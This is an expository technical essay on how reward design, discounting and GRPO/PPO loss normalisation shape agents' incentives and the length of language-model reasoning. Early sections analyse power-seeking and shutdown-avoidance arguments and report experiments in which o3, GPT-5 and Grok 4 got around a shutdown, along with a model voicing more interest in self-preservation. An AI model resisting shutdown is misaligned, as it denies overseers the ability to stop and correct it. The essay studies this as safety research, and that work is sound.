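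Thorstad makes this a general objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent maximises its own values, so what it would do if those values were reshuffled is weak evidence of how it will behave. He also imagines designers replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most rewards would favour entering the network. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between those states, but then the number of states would be a poor guide to its choice in the original problem too.

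For an audit, the objection is largely right. A designer who knows the reward can calculate what it favours and does not need to count alternatives. Counting matters when nobody knows what goal a trained system has learned.

### Whether a trained network pursues its reward

Both sets of theorems describe agents that maximise something, but a trained network may do so only roughly, and may pursue something other than its training reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and doesn't automatically become what the network aims for. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, which is the only red object in training, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the learner explores far more thoroughly than a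 real system could. Turner limits the argument to algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning ahead.

The objection weakens predictions about new situations more than it weakens the audit. Training can favour breaking the vase even if the robot has no goal that involves reward. If some attempts break the vase, arrive sooner and score higher, the algorithm makes those actions more likely. Damage and skipped preparation will turn up in ordinary attempts, but the incentive to avoid pauses affects training only if people or the simulator pause some attempts and the policy can influence when that happens. If no training attempt includes a stop button, the reward provides no direct evidence about how the system will treat one.

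The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Turner's essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select for it over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that a system is less likely to settle on trying to complete the task when reward and task completion often differ slightly. Unlike γ = 1, a discount creates such a difference whenever the system succeeds slowly, because the reward is smaller even though the task is complete.

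The choice of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A system that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted return uses the discount factor each time it acts.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the counting argument to agents that may have learned the wrong goal. They consider all the goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training, assume the agent has learned one of them at random, and put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives a reward once, while carrying on lets the agent reach states it can revisit to collect their rewards repeatedly.

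If a state's discounted number of visits exceeds 1, swapping its reward with that of the shutdown state turns a goal for which shutdown is better into one for which carrying on is better. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals for which one choice is better than the other lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

A higher γ brings more states into the count. A state where the agent can stay forever counts if it is within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore doesn't remove the predicted avoidance if several such states are close by.

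The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The result depends mostly on the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely, which is hard to justify for a real network because it learns some goals more easily than others. The result also relies on rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly, whereas a goal-reached reward ends the episode. The result is a reason to test how a trained system responds to being stopped, but it doesn't estimate how often the system will resist.

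Some evidence comes from language models, although none of it isolates the effect of a discount factor. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 got around it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Instructing Grok 4 to give the shutdown priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

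Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. The resistance could reflect training in which a permanent stop forfeits the goal reward, since the shutdown prevented the models from finishing their task. It could also reflect confusion about which of two instructions to follow, and the effect of clearer wording favours this explanation.

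### Settings that remove the incentives

Lowering γ reduces the time that a policy would spend on preventing a permanent stop, but it increases the gain from breaking things, skipping preparation and avoiding temporary pauses. Raising γ does the opposite. Neither a high nor a low value is safe in itself, so the designer has to deal with the incentives one at a time:

- **Damage.** Set the penalty above the largest gain that damage could bring, in speed or in success probability, and check that careful attempts are still worth making.
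- **Preparation.** Make an essential check part of the goal, so that an attempt which skips it earns 0.
- **Pauses.** Stop the clock. If paused steps don't count towards the discount, the step cost or the limit, a pause leaves the return unchanged at every γ.
- **Permanent stops.** Bootstrap when a person stops the robot, as at a time-out that exists only for training, so that preventing the stop brings no gain. A method without value estimates can mask stopped attempts instead.

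The last two changes remove the incentive from the training signal, but a network could still learn to resist being stopped for some other reason, so it is also worth putting the switch where the policy's actions cannot reach it.

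## Expecting longer reasoning when steps are free

With γ = 1 and no length penalty, training favours any extra reasoning that makes a correct answer more likely, however slightly. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer doesn't change the expected reward, so the reward doesn't discourage it. How much longer responses become depends on how much the extra tokens help with the training problems, and on whether that help is large enough to detect in the rewards.

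### A toy model of the best length

Suppose the chance that a problem remains unsolved halves with every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The success probability after L tokens is

p(L) = 1 − 2^(−L/1000),

which is 50% at 1,000 tokens, 75% at 2,000 and 99.9% at 10,000. It never quite reaches 100%, so at γ = 1 the best length is the episode limit, whatever that limit is. With a discount on every token, the value is γ^L × p(L). It peaks where one more token raises p by the same proportion as it lowers γ^L. For γ close to 1, this happens at

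L* ≈ 1,000 × log₂(1 + 0.000693/(1 − γ)),

where 0.000693 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 1,000. The table also shows a harder problem, for which halving takes 4,000 tokens. The limit is 32,768 tokens.

| γ | Best length, halving every 1,000 tokens | Success | Best length, halving every 4,000 tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 760 | 41% | 920 | 15% |
| 0.9999 | 3,000 | 87% | 5,800 | 63% |
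| 0.99999 | 6,100 | 99% | 16,800 | 95% |
| 1 | 32,768 | over 99.99% | 32,768 | 99.7% |

On the easier problem, going from γ = 0.99999 to γ = 1 raises success by just over one percentage point and makes the response five times as long. On the harder problem, the same change raises success by about five points. A discount that shortens responses to an easy problem with almost no loss of success can therefore noticeably lower success on a hard one.

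Training may not reach the length that maximizes expected reward. At 9,000 tokens, the model in the first column fails once in 512 attempts. If GRPO samples 16 responses of that length, all 16 are correct 97% of the time, and the group then gives no training signal. Longer responses would still earn slightly more reward on average, but the difference is too small for training to pick up. Lengths in real runs often settle well below the limit. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), responses in the open project Light-R1 converged to about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and those in *DAPO* to about 5,000, far below the point where its length penalty begins.

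### Leela Chess Zero in won endgames

Chess is a clean example that doesn't involve language. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the result of a position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A search then explores the positions that could follow and picks a move. For years the network trained on game results alone, so a win on move 190 counted as much as a win on move 60.

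The only deadline was the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. It works like an episode limit that restarts with every capture or pawn move.

Lc0 often shuffled its pieces in won endgames, which users called "trolling". In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, the chess programmer Oliver Brausch posted a game from May 2020 between Lc0 and Stockfish 11, another leading program. Brausch judged the game won for Lc0 from move 40, but Lc0 didn't give checkmate until move 192. It promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, and gave away its last knight on move 143. That left a king and rook against a bare king, an ending that never needs more than 16 moves. Lc0 took 49, one short of a draw under the fifty-move rule. Brausch noted that it played purposefully only when such a draw was close.

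The cause was not a lack of skill. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested a later version of Lc0 on all the non-trivial endgame positions with three or four pieces, for which databases of perfect play exist. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a program could choose slower wins, or keep a won position on every move without getting closer to winning, and still make no mistakes. With a strong network and a search of 400 simulations per move, Lc0 made no mistakes in three-piece endings and 714 in about 20.6 million four-piece positions, or roughly 1 in 29,000. With a king and rook against a king, the network made no mistakes even without the search.

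Each pointless move is another chance to make a mistake, which lowers the expected reward even without discounting. But if the error rate of 1 in 29,000 held throughout a game, 150 extra moves would reduce the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

In May 2020, Lc0's developers added a third output to the network, the *moves-left head*, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The release notes for version 0.25 of Lc0 (2020) list shorter wins as its first intended use. The search compares the predicted length of the game before and after each candidate move. If Lc0 is winning, a move that shortens the game gets a bonus in proportion to the number of moves saved, up to a cap. If Lc0 is losing, a move that lengthens the game gets the bonus instead. The bonus applies only when the estimated result is beyond a threshold, so it has no effect in a balanced position.

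The threshold and the cap control how much winning chance the program can give up for speed. Early test settings, posted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, were a threshold of 0.3 and a cap of 0.9, on a scale where a win is worth 1 more than a draw. In *Lc0 26.2 10x128 nets vs Stockfish 12*, MMarco reported a match in which a later version used a threshold of 0.85 and a cap of 0.1. With these later values, speed counts only once the game is nearly won, and can then outweigh at most a 10% risk of a draw. The game result the network learns to predict is still just a win, draw or loss. The program applies the preference for speed when it chooses a move, although the developers also planned to use it while generating training games, so that the network would learn from more direct endings.

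There is little evidence on how well this worked. In the 2021 thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that the new output didn't appear to add playing strength but tended to reduce the trolling. The same year, a member of the project's mailing list wrote that Lc0 had no metrics or experiments to determine whether it helped. Haque and colleagues left the question of how often Lc0 lengthens its wins to future work.

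The mailing-list discussion also covered changing the reward. In *KataGo*, Smith (2021) pointed to the Go program of that name, which prefers large winning margins to small ones and, by Smith's account, doesn't play slackly when ahead. Smith suggested that a checkmate on move 20 could likewise count for more than one on move 197. Another participant agreed this might help, but saw little use in it if it lowered the chance of winning.

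### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses

The best-known example of a language model's reasoning growing longer during training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a large model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers. Each response could earn two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. Nothing rewarded or penalized length directly.

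DeepSeek's training also penalized additional tokens less than many earlier runs did, because it left out PPO's per-token penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty can keep responses from growing. DeepSeek instead put a small drift term in the loss and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Average response length rose steadily, from hundreds of tokens into the thousands. The version of the paper published in *Nature* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the first version, from January 2025, gave a final figure of 71.0%. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy then jumped.

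The gains were mostly on hard problems, as expected from the toy model. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the first three levels soon leveled off at 90% to 95%. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The content of the responses changed as well. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest checking or reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. This count would rise with response length even if the style of reasoning stayed the same. Length is a weaker explanation for the timing of "wait", which hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

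The curve alone can't establish that longer reasoning caused the gain in accuracy, because the model was learning other things over the same 10,400 steps. The jump at step 8,200 is better evidence, since DeepSeek deliberately changed the length limit, but no parallel run kept the old limit for comparison. Some of the growth in length in runs like this also comes from GRPO's loss formula rather than the reward.

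### How much accuracy the extra tokens buy

Du and colleagues trained one model under four limits and found higher accuracy at every higher limit, a comparison missing from *DeepSeek-R1*. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports an improvement at every stage of the DeepScaleR project, which raised its limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens, although the later stages also benefited from more training.

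DeepSeek also tested R1, the finished model it built with the help of R1-Zero, on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems, more than 18,000 on the hardest, and fewer than 100 on questions such as 1 + 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Sampling 16 answers from GPT-4o and taking the most common one used more tokens than R1 did but barely raised the score. The tokens helped more in one long attempt, where R1 could correct earlier steps, than in many short ones. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much besides length, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap.

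A single long attempt can also get stuck on a wrong path, as R1's reasoning sometimes did. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised R1's AIME 2024 score from 79.8% to 86.7%. A designer who can use more tokens may do better to divide some of them among several attempts than to keep lengthening one.

In other cases, responses grew longer without becoming much more accurate. Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses lengthened but tended to become repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) directly rewarded a model for longer responses to questions about images. Average length grew substantially while accuracy stayed roughly level. These results suggest that longer responses help only a model that can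 already make use of the extra length.

Free tokens don't always lead to longer responses, either. In the same image experiments, responses trained without the length reward became much shorter at first, then stayed short as accuracy improved. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents by relevance, and found that the reward rose throughout training without responses getting noticeably longer. The paper suggests that the starting model already reasoned acceptably and that the task was simpler than mathematics or coding. In the toy model, this corresponds to p(L) already being nearly flat.

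The best evidence of waste is that Liu and colleagues cut the responses of DeepSeek-R1 models by more than two thirds, with no measured loss of accuracy, by using only a tight limit. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still reasons excessively on simple questions. This is consistent with the gains that Du and colleagues found at higher limits, because an undiscounted reward allows a model to use 60,000 tokens on a few very hard problems that need them and waste most of its tokens on the rest.

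### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra tokens can also do harm. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which leading models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one task, they told the model that the user had, for example, an apple and an orange, then inserted one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or irrelevant pieces of Python code, before asking how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. They wrote 2,500 questions of each type.

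The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, the model was asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural version, the model chose how long to reason, and five sampled responses to each question were ranked from shortest to longest. Ranking responses to the same question holds difficulty fixed. Models write more on hard questions, so a plot of accuracy against length across all questions would make long reasoning look harmful even if it helped.

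Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with the probability statements. On questions with the code, it fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning. On questions with five of the probability statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved on questions with the code when asked to reason for longer. Models often considered the simple answer partway through their written reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant details.

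R1's accuracy fell sharply in the natural version but not when the researchers asked it for more reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore reflect confusion that also made the responses longer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both versions, which is stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

When models predicted grades, longer reasoning led several of them to rely on plausible but misleading cues, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues also report that all models did worse on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues as their reasoning got longer. On questions about the models' own attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation in its longer responses.

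The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can hurt but don't show how often it does. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant sentences added, accuracy stayed high as reasoning lengthened. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may handle such distractions better.

Suppose every token in the toy model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading the response permanently astray. The success probability becomes 0.99999^L × p(L), which equals the original model's value under a discount of 0.99999. On the easier problem, it peaks at 93% near 6,100 tokens and drops to 72% at 32,768. The best length is now well below the limit even at γ = 1, because extra tokens lower the success probability. But the reward can only discourage overlong responses on problems where extra tokens do harm during training.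 Training only on clean mathematics problems does not teach a model to stop early on a simple question full of distractions.

Better training can change how accuracy varies with reasoning length. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that reason about sound recordings. Without further training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning grew longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated, with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. Once the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for excessive reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens. The gap between the two peaks is small, and results for reasoning this short may not apply to mathematical solutions that run to thousands of tokens.

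### Output length in newer models

Commercial models wrote much more once their developers trained them to reason. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in the group's benchmark runs Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on its extended reasoning multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

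By late 2025, newer models could reach the same accuracy with far fewer tokens. gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises Epoch AI figures for a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort solved about 27% of them using 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort also solved 27%, using 5 million tokens.

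That is a fall of nearly 90% at equal accuracy, but the two models ran at opposite effort settings, and GPT-5.2 may have known more. The comparison also doesn't show how much GPT-5.2 writes at high effort. In the toy model, a more capable system's chance of failure halves in fewer tokens, so it needs fewer tokens for any given accuracy. Its best length at γ = 1 is still the limit, however, so greater capability doesn't by itself remove the incentive to write more.

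### Estimating the growth before a run

A designer can roughly forecast whether responses will grow during training by sampling the starting model on a few hundred training prompts under several token limits and plotting accuracy against the limit, separately for easy and hard prompts. If accuracy on the hard prompts is still rising at the highest limit, responses will probably grow towards that limit, and raising it during the run is likely to make them longer again. If accuracy levels off at a low limit, as it probably would have for *Rank-R1*, there is less reason to expect growth.

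The forecast can be too low for a model that hasn't yet learned to use long reasoning. R1-Zero's starting model would have gained little from a limit of 65,536 tokens, because it rarely checked its own work. The test is therefore worth repeating on a new checkpoint every thousand steps or so. Some of the test prompts should be simple questions with irrelevant material added, because clean problems alone would not reveal the kind of decline that Gema and colleagues found.

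## Finding out why responses are getting longer

Responses can grow longer during training because longer ones earn more reward, or because the formula that turns rewards into updates favours length. If the extra reasoning produces correct answers, a length penalty will reduce accuracy. If the formula is causing the growth, the designer can correct it and may not need a penalty.

Length growth caused by the reward isn't always useful either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) scored a model's reasoning about sound recordings against a list of written criteria. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so they added a penalty proportional to length. Changing the update formula would not remove this kind of growth.

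### How GRPO divides by length

Write G for the number of responses in a GRPO group, Aᵢ for the advantage of response i and Lᵢ for its length in tokens. Training maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

and the loss is −J. Here ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip limits how far one update can move a token. At the start of an update every ρ is 1, so each token of response i gets a push of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, leaving out the constant 1/G.

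If half the responses in a group are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. The last column instead divides every response by the same constant, here 5,000.

| Response | Push per token, divided by own length | Push per token, divided by 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +0.0020 | +0.0002 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +0.0002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.0020 | −0.0002 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

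GRPO's formula penalizes each token of a 5,000-token wrong answer one tenth as much as each token of a 500-token one. Training therefore shifts probability from short wrong answers to long ones, but among right answers it favors short ones.

Dividing by response length implicitly changes the reward. The gradient of an expected reward is the average of each response's reward times the gradient of its log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. Multiplying every token's term by (R − b)/L, where R is the verifier's reward, b is the group average and L is the response's length in tokens, therefore trains the model as if its reward were (R − b)/L. (This ignores clipping and the division by the standard deviation, and treats b as fixed.) With b = 0.5, a wrong answer scores −0.001 at 500 tokens and −0.0001 at 5,000, so longer wrong answers are penalized less. The update thus contains a length bonus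 for failures and a length penalty for successes, even if the designer set γ = 1 and added no length penalty.

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the pressure to shorten right answers is as strong as the pressure to lengthen wrong ones when both have similar lengths. On its own, dividing by length makes right answers shorter on average and wrong answers longer. The overall average can still rise, because a right answer can shorten only so far before it stops being right, while a wrong one can lengthen up to the length limit.

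Some training results fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method. The version trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one trained on right answers alone.

Agents have the same problem when the formula divides by the number of steps. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design*, the documentation of a system for training web-browsing agents, reports that failed attempts average 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. Dividing by the step count therefore weakens the training signal on a typical failure by a factor of about 2.4 relative to a success. AsyncWebRL divides by a constant 10 instead. The formula may not have caused the gap in step counts, since an agent stops when it reaches its goal and a lost one can continue to the limit. The gap therefore shows how strong the bias is, but not how many steps the bias added.

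### PPO on problems the model never solves

PPO uses a value network, which estimates the final reward from each point in the response. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO lengthens responses when most rewards are negative. Their derivation starts from the error in the value estimate V at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + V(next state) − V(current state),

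with γ = 1. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the later errors with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The reward r comes only at the last token. Write D for the error there, r minus the last value estimate. Across the whole response, D enters the sum of the advantages with a total weight of 1 + λ + λ² + …, which is close to 1/(1 − λ) for a long response. Averaging over the T tokens gives

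average loss ≈ −D/(T(1 − λ)) + remainder.

At the usual λ = 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20. If D is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so longer failures have a lower loss. If D is positive, shorter responses have a lower loss. At λ = 1, the leading term no longer depends on length, but errors in the value estimates can add up in proportion to length. Fatemi and colleagues found that training was slower and less stable at this setting.

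The factor 1/T in this result comes from averaging over the tokens, as in GRPO. PPO's original formula sums over them, which makes the leading term −D/(1 − λ) at any length. The argument therefore applies to PPO as programmers usually implement it, with an average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined five open-source implementations, including those in TRL and verl, and found that all five divided by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division does no harm.

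The proof's weakness is its remainder term, which is bounded by ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change in the value estimate from one token to the next. The length term exceeds that bound only if ε is below |D|/T, which is 0.00005 for a 10,000-token response with D = −0.5. Real value estimates probably change by more than that between tokens, although their errors may partly cancel.

To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it failed even after extensive sampling. Every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. This correlation is weak evidence, because the formula lowers the loss whenever failed responses get longer, whatever the cause. The growth itself is better evidence, because all responses earned the same reward, so longer ones cannot have become more common by producing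 right answers.

A perfect value network would have predicted −0.5 throughout, leaving nothing to learn. Fatemi and colleagues explain that a penalty on changes to the value network keeps its estimate between its initial value near zero and the true reward, so each failure continues to count as slightly worse than expected.

Responses became shorter on problems that the model sometimes solved. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. On all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose as length fell, even at 16%, where most rewards were negative at first. The evidence that responses grow is therefore stronger for problems that the model never solves than for problems that it usually fails.

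They then used this to shorten the responses of finished reasoning models, training them for fewer than 60 PPO steps on eight solvable problems. Average length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for a larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly for both, but only because of a large gain on science questions. Both models lost 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics tests.

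When the model never solves a problem, every advantage in GRPO is 0, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model affects training. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on the four olympiad problems, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. A batch full of problems the model can't solve can therefore shorten responses under GRPO, even though it can lengthen them under PPO.

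Fatemi and colleagues also object to the usual explanation of GRPO's bias. They point out that when a response gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the length it is divided by. This is correct for the response as a whole, but the push on each token still shrinks. They propose instead that penalizing a wrong answer lowers the probability of the end-of-text token that finished it, which makes the model more likely to continue. Changing the normalizer would not remove that effect. But penalizing responses that continued past the same point and failed also lowers the probability of continuing, so the net effect depends on whether stopping or continuing fails more often.

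### Check 1: plot right and wrong answers separately

A designer should begin by splitting the usual plot of average length into one curve for right answers and one for wrong answers, then watch how the gap between them changes. A gap alone proves little, because hard questions take more tokens and also produce more errors. Fatemi and colleagues measured answers from four models and found that wrong answers were longer on every test. Phi-4, a model without long reasoning, averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong on one set of mathematics problems.

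The gap between the average lengths of wrong and right answers can widen just because the mix of questions behind each average changes. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers come from easy questions and average 1,000 tokens, and the other half come from hard questions and average 4,000. Once the model learns the easy questions, its average wrong answer rises from 2,500 tokens to 4,000, even if it handles the hard ones exactly as before. With GRPO, the designer can avoid this problem by dividing the average wrong length by the average right length for each prompt whose group contains both, and tracking that ratio on a fixed set of prompts.

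The steadily rising length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which prompted much of this research, is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared the model with its starting model on 500 mathematics questions. The average length of right answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and that of wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. If the division by length had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown faster than right ones. But the comparison neither confirms the bias nor rules it out, because it left out cut-off responses, which would have raised the average for wrong answers, and because R1-Zero's remaining errors probably came from harder questions than the starting model's did.

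*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern closer to the predicted one, on a much smaller scale. Between an early and a late stage of GRPO training on school arithmetic, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. The measurements covered 100 questions, and the model probably got only about 20 of them wrong, so the 14-token increase could be chance.

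The curves suggest different causes:

- **Wrong answers lengthen, right ones don't, and accuracy is flat.** The update formula is the main suspect, and the next check tests it directly.
- **Both lengthen and accuracy rises on hard prompts.** The growth is probably useful, at least in part. Comparing accuracy at equal length can show how much.
- **Both lengthen and accuracy is flat.** Some other part of the reward may favour length, or the model may be adding text that makes no difference to the answer.
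- **Both shorten.** The training problems may be too easy, or right answers may dominate the updates. If accuracy on hard prompts is also falling, the model is losing reasoning it needs.

### Check 2: change the normalizer

The most direct test is to start two runs from the same checkpoint and change only the divisor. One run divides each response's total loss by that response's length, and the other divides it by the same constant for every response. Liu and colleagues use the maximum response length as the constant and call their method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. The division triples the advantages when one answer in eight is right, but only doubles them when four are. Testing the removal of the standard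 deviation in a separate run isolates the effect of dividing by length.

The new constant also changes the size of the updates. If the constant is the 8,192-token limit and the average response is 1,000 tokens, a typical response contributes about an eighth as much to the update as before. The designer can choose a constant near the current average length to keep the two runs comparable.

Liu and colleagues trained a base model of 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, length and reward rose together under both methods. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. A run with a second model, from the Llama family, gave a similar result. This suggests that the early growth, which also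 occurred under Dr. GRPO, accompanied real improvement, while the later growth came largely from GRPO's formula.

Removing the division by length doesn't always shorten responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with a variant called GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses lengthened under GRPO and shortened under GSPO, although both losses divide by length.

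They attribute this to clipping. GRPO drops individual tokens whose probability has already moved too far, while GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response and drops all its tokens together when that ratio has moved too far. The usual settings allow more movement up than down, so GSPO drops more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

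Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. Responses became longer than under GSPO, and accuracy rose:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO → LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO → LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% |

Cancelling the same division shortened responses for one group of researchers and lengthened them for another. The effect depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the updates.

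The training data can also reverse the trend. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model with GSPO on mixed science questions, and responses got shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems and kept the algorithm the same, responses got longer. If two runs differ in both data and normalizer, you therefore can't tell which difference changed the length.

If responses stop getting longer under the constant divisor and accuracy holds, the old formula was causing the growth, and the designer should keep the constant divisor before considering any length penalty. If growth continues much as before, the cause is in the reward, the data or some other part of the algorithm. If responses grow faster and accuracy rises too, the old formula was suppressing useful reasoning.

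The correction may leave other findings unchanged. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers. The length bias could have distorted this comparison, but repeating it with the corrected formula gave the same accuracy trends.

### Check 3: compare accuracy at equal length

When length and accuracy rise together, the accuracy gain may come from better reasoning, from using more tokens, or from both. For example, *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO so that tokens where the model's two most likely choices were close in probability get more of the credit for a right answer and less of the blame for a wrong one. Over five pairs of runs with a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 29.4% to 36.0%, and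 average length rose from 1,208 tokens to 3,275.

Two of the five plain GRPO runs ended with very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens under a training limit of 10,240. The new method's largest gains, 9.5 and 7.6 points, were over these two runs. Across all ten runs, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.87. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding overly short answers, and the paper calls for a plain GRPO baseline of matching length.

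The division by length can't explain those short answers, because this version of GRPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. The five plain runs differed only in which 2,048 training problems they used, yet their average answer lengths ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. A difference that large between two single runs may therefore come from the sample of problems rather than the method. If the budget allows, a designer should repeat each run with several samples of problems.

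The designer can compare the old and new checkpoints at the same length by plotting each one's accuracy against the token limit, as in the forecast before a run. A model that answers only at the end will score badly at a low limit even if its reasoning is sound, so it helps to prompt for a final answer when the model reaches the limit.

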